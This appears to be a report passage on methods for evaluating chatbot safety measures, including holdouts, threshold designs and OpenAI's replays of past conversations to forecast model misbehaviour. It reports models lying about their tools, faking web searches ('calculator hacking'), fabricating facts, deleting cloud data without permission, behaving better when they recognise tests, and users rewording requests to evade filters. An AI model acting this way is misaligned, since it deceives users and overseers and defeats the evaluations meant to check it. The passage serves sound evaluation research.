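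β = 1.2*e*₁ + 0.1*e*₂ − 0.3*e*₃

Here *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ are the effects in the first, second and third months of exposure. The third month's effect has a negative weight, so a larger long-run benefit makes the limit look less effective. If the limit prevented 50 calls in its third month instead of 30, β would be +1, and the limit would appear to cause harm.

Researchers can avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure. In month 3, for example, region A has 20 fewer calls than region C, which is the effect of two months with the limit. *Sample Size Calculations for Stepped Wedge Designs with Treatment Effects* points out that researchers must decide which effect they want to estimate, and that the choice can strongly affect how large a trial they need. In this example, the average effect over the first three months of exposure is −20 calls, and the effect after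 three months is −30.

Measuring the effect of the longest exposures requires an extra assumption, because every region has the limit by month 4 and none directly shows what would have happened without it. The analyst can work this out from region C by assuming that the first month with the limit prevents 10 calls, whichever month it is. *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) covers the case where that assumption fails because the effect depends on the calendar date. For instance, an age limit might work less well after a video on how to get round it becomes popular.

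A stepped wedge also measures the limit's effect in some regions while others don't have it yet. If teenagers in region A can use accounts registered in region C until month 4, part of the limit's effect will appear only after the last step, when no region without the limit is left for comparison. The order also needs to be random, because if the company starts where complaints are rising fastest, the regions no longer make a fair comparison.

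### Users kept on the old version

A company can measure what a change does after six months or a year by using a holdout, a small random group that stays on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. A holdout of 1% of the invented product's users would contain 100,000 people, enough to follow common outcomes month by month. Whether it is acceptable to withhold a safety measure for that long is a separate question.

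Long comparisons matter because people's reactions change over time. A novelty effect is a reaction to a change that fades once the change is no longer new. Habituation is gradually getting used to something and responding to it less. For example, reminders to take a break may work well for a week before people start dismissing them without reading them.

A holdout can separate habituation from other changes over time if the company releases part of it later. Suppose that six months after the launch of break reminders, the makers turn them on for half of the holdout. A week later, they count sessions of more than two hours per 100 users:

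| Group | Long sessions per 100 users |
|---|---|
| Still without reminders | 20 |
| With reminders for one week | 12 |
| With reminders for six months | 18 |

The reminders prevent 8 long sessions per 100 users in the first week but only 2 after six months. Because all three figures come from the same calendar week, news or other product updates can't easily explain the difference, as they could if the makers had only compared the effect at launch with the effect six months later. The groups have to remain comparable, though. If people who hate reminders leave the product, the six-month figure will describe only those who stayed. The makers should also hold out a share of new users, because people who have never used the product without reminders may react to them differently.

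Nearly everyone around the members of a holdout has the new version, so even a perfect holdout doesn't show what the product would be like if nobody had it. In the vaccine example, this kind of comparison greatly understated the global effect.

For the filter, the error goes the other way. Suppose 99% of users have the filter, and half of blocked attempts move to the remaining accounts, the holdout. Of 10,000 weekly attempts, 7,920 are blocked, and 3,960 of those then succeed in the holdout, on top of the 100 successes by its own users. Successes per user are about 200 times as high in the holdout as elsewhere, so the filter appears to cut harm by 99.5% when the true figure is 80%. The holdout also raises total successes to about 6,000 a week, from 2,000 if every user had the filter, although fewer attempts would move if unfiltered accounts were hard to find.

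Yu and colleagues try to correct this kind of comparison on their ride-hailing platform, where passengers stay in a group with a subsidy or a group without one for two to four weeks. They record the supply of drivers and the demand for rides each hour, then estimate how the subsidy changes both and how both affect each group's spending. They use the fitted model to predict what would happen if everyone or nobody had the subsidy. This works only if passengers affect one another solely through supply, demand and the share of people with the subsidy. A chatbot company would similarly need to measure whatever its users share, such as wordings that evade its safeguards, and much of that sharing happens outside the product.

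## Testing a safety measure without leaving a group unprotected

A holdout for the filter would leave 100,000 people for months with a version that still answers harmful requests. The argument against this has three premises:

1. The makers have good reason to believe that the filter reduces harm.
2. If it does, keeping it from some users exposes people to harm that the makers could have prevented.
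3. Neither those users nor the people they might hurt agreed to take part.

On this argument, the makers should not leave any users without the safety change. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, likewise note that exempting some Facebook users from moderation would leave up content that may harm others, and that malicious users could exploit the exemption.

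### Belief and equipoise

Doctors who test a promising drug also have to withhold it from some patients. They once justified this by having no preference between the treatments. According to *Does equipoise exist for masking children for COVID-19?*, the ethicist Benjamin Freedman objected in 1987 that investigators almost always have a preference, so this standard would rule out most trials. He proposed clinical equipoise instead, which requires that experts as a group be uncertain which treatment is better. His view became widely accepted, partly because many treatments that clinicians strongly believed in later failed in randomised trials.

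The experts don't have to be evenly split. *Rejoinder*, a 2026 article on adaptive trials, argues that if 40% of experts favour a treatment and may ethically give it to all their patients, it can't be unethical to give it to some patients at random.

Binik, Weijer and colleagues (2011), in *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, extend clinical equipoise to trials that randomise schools or towns. They argue that giving a control group usual care is not unfair as long as informed experts would disagree about which option is better. Early trends often disappear, so researchers may continue the trial until its results would convince those experts.

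Critics such as Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reply that equipoise comes from a doctor's duty to patients and has no place in research. Binik and colleagues base it instead on the trust between the state and research subjects. An AI company is neither a doctor nor a state, so it would need its own account of what it owes its users. It can still ask whether informed outsiders would disagree.

Few experts would doubt the value of a filter that refuses instructions for making a nerve agent, but disagreement is more likely over changes to how a chatbot treats people in distress. OpenAI supported its May 2026 safety update with internal tests, in which safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. An expert could accept both figures and still doubt that the people in those conversations fared better, partly because OpenAI had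 also thought the update that made GPT‑4o sycophantic was an improvement.

### What a staged rollout withholds

The second premise seems to count against ordinary releases too, because a staged rollout keeps a new safeguard from most users for a while. Suppose the filter reaches 1% of the 10 million users in the first week, 10% in the second, 50% in the third and everyone in the fourth. The rollout then adds up to 23.9 million user-weeks without the filter. Withholding it from 1% of users for the next 26 weeks would add only 2.6 million.

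But a count of user-weeks doesn't account for misusers who look for unprotected accounts. If half of blocked attempts move to such accounts, as in the earlier examples, the rollout's three weeks of partial coverage allow about 21,600 more harmful successes than full coverage would. The holdout allows about 4,000 extra successes a week, or about 105,000 over 26 weeks. That is about five times as many as the rollout allows, even though the holdout has about a ninth as many unprotected user-weeks.

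A holdout from break reminders doesn't have this problem, since nobody goes looking for an account without them. Comparing holdouts to rollouts is therefore a fair defence of holdouts from measures that protect the user, but a poor defence of holdouts from filters against misuse. A rollout is also meant to protect people, by catching faults before they reach everyone.

### Consent and the Facebook experiment

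Most of the debate about consent to online experiments goes back to a study in which Facebook changed how much emotional content appeared in people's News Feeds to see whether it affected what they wrote. The sample size was 689,003, as quoted in *In defense of Facebook* (Yarkoni, 2014). People whose feeds were less negative used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones.

The study caused an outcry after it appeared in the scientific journal *PNAS* in June 2014. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main complaints: participants had consented only to Facebook's standard terms of service, and the study had no meaningful third-party ethical review. The journal published an expression of concern. Chow's *Journal Addresses Uproar Over Facebook Emotion Study* quotes the editor of *PNAS* as writing that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow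 the Common Rule, the US regulations on research with human subjects. The editor was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent and the right to opt out.

The episode exposed an odd incentive for companies to keep their experiments private. The Petrie-Flom Center's *informed consent in social media research* (2014) points out that the controversy would not have arisen if Facebook had run the same manipulation for purely internal purposes. Facebook drew criticism because it tried to answer a general scientific question and published the result.

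Michelle Meyer (Petrie-Flom Center, 2015) argues that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing version A on everyone based on intuition. She calls the tendency to see risk only in the experiment the "A/B illusion". Meyer and colleagues later tested for it in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Bownds (2019), in *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them*, quotes their finding that people often approved of introducing either of two untested policies for everyone but disapproved of an experiment comparing them.

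Other researchers dispute this. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) report that the effect disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested once they corrected a statistical problem. In their own work, people disliked an experiment no more than its worst condition. A later team also concluded that the effect was not robust. But in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that the team's own direct replication reproduced it.

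This dispute is about what people object to, so it can't settle what companies may do. Meyer's argument shows that launching a change without consent also needs a justification, but that doesn't justify testing one without consent.

Recent complaints about AI products concern secrecy as much as experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic placed hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that these drew criticism because users expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them it won't. Anthropic then decided to make the limits visible. They were part of a launch, not a test. *Untangling research and practice* similarly argues that the Facebook debate focused on consent forms and review boards and missed people's discomfort with the company's everyday practices.

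AI companies have usually explained their tests after users noticed them. In September 2025, after GPT‑4o users reacted strongly, the head of ChatGPT wrote that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system" for sensitive conversations (reproduced in Willison, 2025). In April 2026, Anthropic tested a cheaper plan without Claude Code on about 2% of new subscribers, but it also changed the public pricing page by mistake, which alarmed many people outside the test. *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (Willison, 2026) quotes an OpenAI engineering lead who responded by promising to consult users well before important changes.

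A test may also affect people who don't use the product. In a discussion of *Please do not A/B test my workflow* (ramoz, 2026), a complaint about Claude Code, one commenter noted that employers use language models in hiring and called an undeclared test in that setting "ethically horrendous". The victim of a harmful request can't consent to a holdout, just as a job applicant can't consent to such a test.

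The EU AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), exempts research and testing before an AI system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test on a live chatbot therefore can't rely on the exemption, though this alone doesn't mean that users must consent. The Council of the EU describes a package of amendments that aims for broader use of real-world testing, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* dates the package's entry into force to 27 July 2026.

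When a measure protects the user, a company could announce a holdout, a group that doesn't get the measure, and let anyone leave it. But announcing a holdout from a misuse filter would tell misusers that some accounts are unfiltered, so the company has good reason to look for designs that need no unprotected group. Most of these designs estimate a local effect, not the global one.

### Shadow mode

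In shadow mode, the filter scores every request and records what it would have done, but doesn't act on the request. The makers learn how many requests it would refuse, and reviewers can check a sample of those to estimate how many refusals would be mistakes. If an older filter is already running, the makers can compare the two on the same requests, and nobody loses protection. If there is no older filter, everyone is unprotected while the new one runs in shadow mode, so a long trial withholds far more protection than a small holdout would.

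Shadow mode doesn't estimate the filter's causal effect, because the filter never actually refuses a request. The log might show that the filter would block 8,000 of 10,000 harmful attempts a week, but not how many of those 8,000 would succeed after rewording, because users have had no reason to reword them.

A shadow test of a detector for suicidal users would identify people in danger without helping them, so the company should decide before the test starts which cases its staff will act on.

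### Conversations on either side of a threshold

A working filter already treats some very similar requests differently. If it refuses requests that score 0.80 or more, a request at 0.801 gets a refusal and one at 0.799 gets an answer, though the two may be almost equally harmful. A regression discontinuity design compares what happens after requests just above and just below the threshold.

In practice, other rules also refuse some requests below the threshold and let some above it through. The fuzzy version of the design allows for this:

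effect at the threshold = (*Y*₊ − *Y*₋) / (*X*₊ − *X*₋)

Here *Y*₊ and *Y*₋ are the average outcomes just above and just below the threshold, and *X*₊ and *X*₋ are the shares of requests refused on each side. Suppose users whose requests score just above the threshold make an average of 0.30 harmful requests in the following week, and those just below make 0.50. The filter refuses 90% of requests just above the threshold and 10% just below. The effect of a refusal is then (0.30 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.10) = −0.25 harmful requests per user in that week. This estimate applies to users whose request is refused only because it scored above the threshold.

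The makers also have to choose how far from the threshold to look. A wide range includes requests that differ in more than their treatment, while a narrow one leaves little data. The usual compromise is to fit a line on each side of the threshold and give more weight to requests closer to it.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this method on 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from most viewers if its score passed one threshold, and deleted it and warned the author if the score passed a higher one.

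| Effect of deletion on first-time offenders | After 7 days | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments hidden or deleted | −0.12 | −0.19 |
| All later posts and comments | −4.6 | −2.0 (not significant) |

People just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week, so deletion cut that number by about half. The fall in rule-breaking lasted, but people gradually went back to posting as much as before. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other participants. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on later behaviour.

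These results hold only at the thresholds Facebook had chosen. Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment up. The outcome also counts only comments that Facebook acted on, so people who learned to word threats more carefully would look like people who had stopped making them.

The comparison fails if people can choose which side of the threshold they fall on. A chatbot makes this easy because a refusal tells the user that the wording scored too high. Suppose 900 casual users and 100 determined misusers would initially score just above the threshold, and the same numbers just below it. Whatever reply they get, the casual users each make 0.4 harmful requests the following week and the misusers each make 3. If the misusers above the threshold reword their requests until they score just below it, the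 average is 0.40 harmful requests per user above the threshold and 0.87 below it. Refusals would seem to cut harmful requests by more than half, even though they had no effect on how many anyone made the following week.

The makers can check for this by counting the scores on each side of the threshold. Here they would find 1,100 users just below it and only 900 just above. They can reduce the problem by using only each person's first request near the threshold, before the filter has given any clue about where the threshold is.

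### Two levels of strictness

Threshold comparisons also give estimates with very high variance, according to *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021), which recommends a tie-breaker design, a compromise between a threshold comparison and a full randomised trial. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) explains that, typically, the highest-ranked people always get the treatment, the lowest-ranked never do, and researchers randomise those in the middle. Universities have used such designs to decide which new students to offer remedial English. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) adds that the design can estimate effects across a range of rankings, not just at the threshold.

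The makers could do something similar by randomly giving each user a refusal threshold of 0.7 or 0.9. Every user would then have a filter that refuses the most dangerous requests, and only requests scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 would be treated differently. These are the requests where experts are most likely to disagree about whether refusing does more good than harm. Each user should keep the same threshold, so that repeating a refused request doesn't get it past the filter.

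Suppose that of 10,000 weekly harmful attempts, 6,000 score above 0.9 and 2,000 score between 0.7 and 0.9. If everyone had the strict filter, which blocks scores above 0.7, 2,000 attempts would succeed, compared with 4,000 under the lenient filter, which blocks only scores above 0.9. In an evenly split test, the strict filter blocks 1,000 attempts that the lenient one would allow. If users retry half of these on lenient accounts, the strict arm has 1,000 successes and the lenient arm has 2,500. Doubling the difference to cover all users gives an estimate of 3,000 successes prevented, but the true figure is 2,000. Everyone has some protection in this test, but the estimate is still 50% too high, as it was in the ordinary user-level test.

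Varying the filter's strictness is the easiest of these designs to adapt for measuring the global effect. The makers could assign the strict filter to whole regions, or to the whole product in randomly chosen weeks, without ever removing protection. They would still need to account for spillovers between regions or carryover between weeks.

The same approach can also compare two different kinds of protection, such as a flat refusal and a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details. Any such test compares one safeguard with another, so it can't show whether either is better than nothing. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes a trial in which mouth rinses without alcohol performed about as well as the standard rinse, which contains alcohol. The researchers concluded that the alcohol was unnecessary, which is reasonable only because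 they already had grounds to think the standard rinse worked. Without such grounds, two new filters that perform equally well may both be useless.

The difference between two safeguards is usually smaller than the difference between a safeguard and nothing. If the difference is a quarter as large and the outcome varies as much, the test needs 16 times as many users to detect it.

### Encouraging people to use a safeguard

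If a safeguard is optional, the makers can leave it available to everyone and randomise who gets a prompt to turn it on. Suppose that 5% of users without a prompt turn on break reminders, compared with 25% of those with one. The unprompted group has 20.0 long sessions per 100 users, and the prompted group has 18.8. The effect of the prompt is −1.2. Only an extra 20% of users turned on the reminders, so the makers divide by 0.20, using the same ratio as in the fuzzy threshold comparison:

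−1.2 / 0.20 = −6 long sessions per 100 users who turned reminders on because of the prompt

The division is valid if the prompt affects people only by getting them to use the reminders, and if it discourages nobody from using them. The first condition is doubtful here, because a message about taking breaks may itself remind people to take one. If that accounted for 0.4 of the 1.2, the effect of the reminders would be −0.8/0.20 = −4.

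The estimate covers only people whom a prompt can persuade to turn on the reminders. Dividing by 0.20 makes the standard error five times as large, so the makers need about 25 times as many users to estimate the effect as precisely as they could if everyone followed their assignment. The design suits only safeguards that people might want for themselves, since someone who wants a harmful answer won't accept an invitation to block it.

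### A trial with volunteers

The makers can also ask for consent and randomise only the people who agree. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Taming toxic talk*. They worked with moderators of seven Reddit communities and invited 7,393 people whose comments moderators had removed and a classifier had rated as toxic. Each of the 893 who agreed was randomly assigned either a conversation with a chatbot that encouraged them to reflect on their behaviour or no further contact. Moderators kept removing toxic comments as usual, so the control group missed only the conversation.

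The first chatbots asked people to explain the removed comment, told stories about the effects of toxicity or appealed to community norms. Many people found them condescending, and 29% of the conversations included hostility. In a second round, less confrontational chatbots asked about productive conversations or about something the person wasn't proud of. Hostility fell to 11% of conversations, 34% included some reflection, and some people promised to change.

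Foote and colleagues found no significant effect over the following month on how toxic people's comments were, how much they posted or whether moderators removed another of their comments. In the second round, the only one with data on suspensions, Reddit suspended about the same number of people in each group. A company that judged the chatbots by their transcripts would have considered the second version a success.

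The null result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Roughly 60–70% of the control group had another comment removed. Talking to a chatbot changed that share by an estimated −2.4 percentage points in the first round (95% interval −13.2 to +8.4) and +0.2 points in the second (−8.0 to +8.5). The conversations were also short, with a median of three messages from each side.

Only 12% of the people invited took part, and the wording of the invitation affected who did. About 20% accepted when the invitation mentioned their removed comment, compared with 9% when it asked more generally about how they used Reddit. Volunteers who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to have hostile conversations, so the people who reflected may have been those who rarely caused trouble anyway. The selection would probably be worse in a test of a filter against misuse, because the people the filter is meant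 to stop have a strong reason to decline.

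## Replaying past conversations through the changed model

A replay doesn't require anyone to take part, so it can include conversations from people who would decline to volunteer for a trial. The developers take a real conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the old and new models each write the next reply. They then grade both replies. No user sees the new reply, so a bad one can't hurt anybody, and nobody has to go without a safeguard for the comparison.

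Two models can answer the same message, so the makers can observe both potential outcomes of the next reply. Each context, meaning the conversation up to and including that message, therefore serves as its own control. In a user-level test, nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same user.

Suppose the makers retrain their model and replay 1 million contexts. Both models give a harmful reply in 70 of them, only the old model does in 30, and only the new one does in 10. Harmful replies fall from 100 to 80. The 70 shared failures cancel out, so only the 40 contexts where the models differ add to the uncertainty. The standard error of the difference is √40, or about 6.3 replies. With a separate million contexts for each model, the standard error would have been √(100 + 80), or about 13.4, and the makers couldn't have distinguished the fall of 20 from chance.

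Pairing helps less when the two models fail in different contexts. In its system card (safety report) for GPT‑5.6, OpenAI compared a model's real replies with its replayed ones and found that pairing hardly changed the margins of error.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses replays to forecast a new model's behaviour. They write *X* → *Y* when model *X* replies to conversations that users had with model *Y*. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT‑5.4 continues conversations from the time when people were using GPT‑5.2. The method has five steps:

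1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with *Y*. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and drop the rest.
2. Have *X* write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each category of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate, *r*(*X* → *Y*), is the forecast of *r*(*X*), the rate after *X* launches.
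5. After the launch, apply the same graders to *X*'s real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People planning to misuse the product have a reason to use temporary chats or refuse data sharing, so the sample may contain too few of the people a misuse filter is meant to stop.

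Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. Models often recognise invented tests, and may then behave better than usual. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues asked GPT‑5.2 to tell tests from real use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

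### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common. It covers nine categories, such as hate and extremism, at the launches of GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4.

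| Size of the actual change | Replay correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Replay did much better than challenging prompts on the large changes, but three of the six misses by challenging prompts were for extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so the scores couldn't show whether the rate would rise or fall. Without those three, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and challenging prompts in 7 of 10. On the smaller changes, replay did little better than chance, and a developer can't know before a launch which rates will change a lot.

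Unlike challenging prompts, a replay also directly forecasts each rate. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. For GPT‑5.4, OpenAI forecast rates for 20 categories of misbehaviour. The table shows six of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT‑5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT‑5.4 | GPT‑5.4's actual rate |
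|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that GPT‑5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT‑5.2 was nearly exact. But the forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

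They also tested whether replay was better than simply assuming that GPT‑5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT‑5.2. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of cases that they later counted. For a forecast *p* and *K* cases in *N* replies:

score = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The one-sided *p*-value was 0.66, so the test gave no evidence that replay was better overall.

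Three categories largely determine that result. Without fabricated facts and calculator hacking, replay would have had the smaller average error, but its entire advantage would have come from the category of lying about tools. Replay's gains and losses in the other 17 categories nearly cancel. Assuming no change is also accurate when rates change little, and GPT‑5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT‑5.2 in many categories. Replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

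The team finished its GPT‑5.4 forecasts after the launch. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, made the simulation more realistic after the launch, and registered a new set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until 21 April, so those results could not have influenced the forecasts. But a company deciding whether to launch would have had only the March set.

The *p*-value for the comparison with unchanged rates was 0.64 for the March forecasts and 0.20 for the April ones. It rose to 0.66 when the team corrected a copying error in GPT‑5.2's rate of fabricated facts. The team also corrected its estimates from challenging prompts after seeing the results. Replay still did better than the corrected estimates (*p* = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation.

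OpenAI does not expect replaying past conversations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the contexts where a failure is likely and reweighting the results. This works only if the product's makers can guess which contexts those are.

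The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. In a simulated launch of GPT‑5.1, it found calculator hacking, which OpenAI had learned about only after the real launch. Because this is a single, fairly common behaviour, it is weak evidence of how many others the search would miss.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product, or because people's conversations have changed since the company collected the prefixes. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT‑5.4 on its own conversations:

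- **Environment error** is the gap between *r*(5.4 → 5.4) and *r*(5.4). The model and the conversations are the same, so a gap beyond chance comes from the simulation.
- **Prefix shift** is the gap between *r*(5.4 → 5.2) and *r*(5.4 → 5.4). The model and the simulation are the same, so a gap beyond chance comes from the conversations.

Written as ratios, the two multiply to give the full error:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)]

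They can therefore cancel out. If the simulation halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will look perfect.

For GPT‑5.4, the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the simulation alone must have made it at least eight times too low (21 / 2.5 ≈ 8). The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product's, a problem it has since fixed.

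Prefix shift was smaller, but conversations still change over time. A typical category's rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available.

For GPT‑5.6, OpenAI tried to cancel out environment error by replaying the same conversations through the new and old models and comparing the two simulated rates. If the simulation halves both rates, their ratio is still correct. OpenAI used this method to predict that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% and that disallowed mental health replies would fall by roughly 40%. The ratio will be wrong if the simulation affects one model more than the other, for example because only one of them relies on a search tool that the simulation imitates badly.

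OpenAI also measured the environment error directly by replaying GPT‑5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as concealing uncertainty. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT‑5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

Agents that act through tools are harder to replay. A coding agent can delete files or send data over a network, so letting an unreleased model repeat old tasks on live systems could cause the harm the company wants to predict. OpenAI instead has another model imitate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave this imitator the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, past examples of tool responses and read-only access to some services. They then showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asked which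 was real. The judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitator lacked the extra information.

In one check of this version, OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks and predicted that GPT‑5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT‑5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size in its employees' real use. OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of more than 54,000 internal tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that results from its own staff do not directly measure safety among customers.

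### How users react to a filter or an age rule

Prefix shift measures how much the change in the mix of conversations from one model to the next affects the new model's misbehaviour. The mix depends on who uses the product, what is in the news and how people respond to the model's earlier replies, so prefix shift includes some adaptation by users. Prefix shift was small between GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4.

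That doesn't show users will adapt little to a strict filter. People who moved from GPT‑5.2 to GPT‑5.4 had little to adapt to, because they could mostly keep asking for the same things in the same way. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence about sudden, large changes in what a model can do.

A filter gives some users a strong reason to change what they write. Suppose the makers replay last month's 10,000 harmful attempts through the filter, which blocks 8,000 of them, so they forecast 2,000 successes. After the launch, users reword half of the blocked attempts, and half of the reworded ones get through. That adds 2,000 successes, so the real total is 4,000, twice the forecast. Even a perfect simulation of the filter would not prevent this error, because the replayed messages stay the same.

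The makers also need to replay the whole product, not just the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) notes that its replays measure the model without the other layers of protection around it, so OpenAI expects fewer bad replies in real use. A replay of the invented product without its filter would not show the filter's effect.

An age rule can change the mix of conversations even more. A replay can show how a model with stricter rules for under-18s would answer messages that teenagers have already sent, but not how many teenagers would claim to be adults, move to a competitor or stop mentioning their problems. If the rule shut teenagers out completely, their conversations would disappear from the next month's sample, whether or not the teenagers were any safer.

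The makers can measure how users adapt once some people have the new version. In a test that randomises regions, they could collect prefixes from filtered and unfiltered regions and replay both sets through the old model. Because the model is the same for both, any difference beyond chance in its harmful replies would come from what the users wrote. This requires a live test, so it can't improve a forecast made before anyone has used the filter.

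### Replays by outside researchers

Outside researchers can't normally see a company's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat is a public collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access to GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4 and agreed to the release of their chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these public conversations through GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using the public data, they also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% by guessing.

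*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested five OpenAI models in a similar way, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The real rates varied by a factor of about 10,000, so the forecasts were accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but far too imprecise to measure a 20% improvement. The replay also reproduced GPT‑5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, even though the models in the original conversations never did it.

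The public data worked much worse for failures involving tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as in other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader only raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

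Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT‑5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations, the two rankings were nearly the same. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings may reflect the general quality of the models, and that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

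An outsider could use the same approach to check whether a retrained model gives worse replies than its predecessor, as long as the company keeps both available.

### What happens after the next reply

A replay estimates the average difference between the new and old models' next replies in conversations that took place with the old model. This is narrower than the effect of using the new model for whole conversations, because the new model would then have written the earlier replies too.

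Suppose 100 conversations about a user's delusion escalate under the old model, which then gives a bad reply in 60 of them. The new model gives a bad reply in 30 of the same contexts, so the replay shows a 50% reduction. But if the new model had handled these conversations from the start, only 50 of them might have escalated. With the same 30% failure rate, it would give 15 bad replies, a 75% reduction. The replay could also overstate the reduction if the new model kept people talking longer and more conversations escalated.

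Companies can extend a replay by having another model play the user. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is some evidence that single replies are enough to forecast overall rates when two models are similar, but it doesn't cover a change that makes users behave differently.

OpenAI also runs tests in which simulated users respond to the model and try to draw out bad replies. In these tests, 99.1% of GPT‑5.6 Sol's replies about mental health were acceptable, up from 82.0% for GPT‑5.5, but the share for self-harm fell slightly, from 86.8% to 85.6%. The conversations are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't predict results in ordinary use. The results also depend on how well a model can imitate a person in distress or someone determined to get around a refusal.

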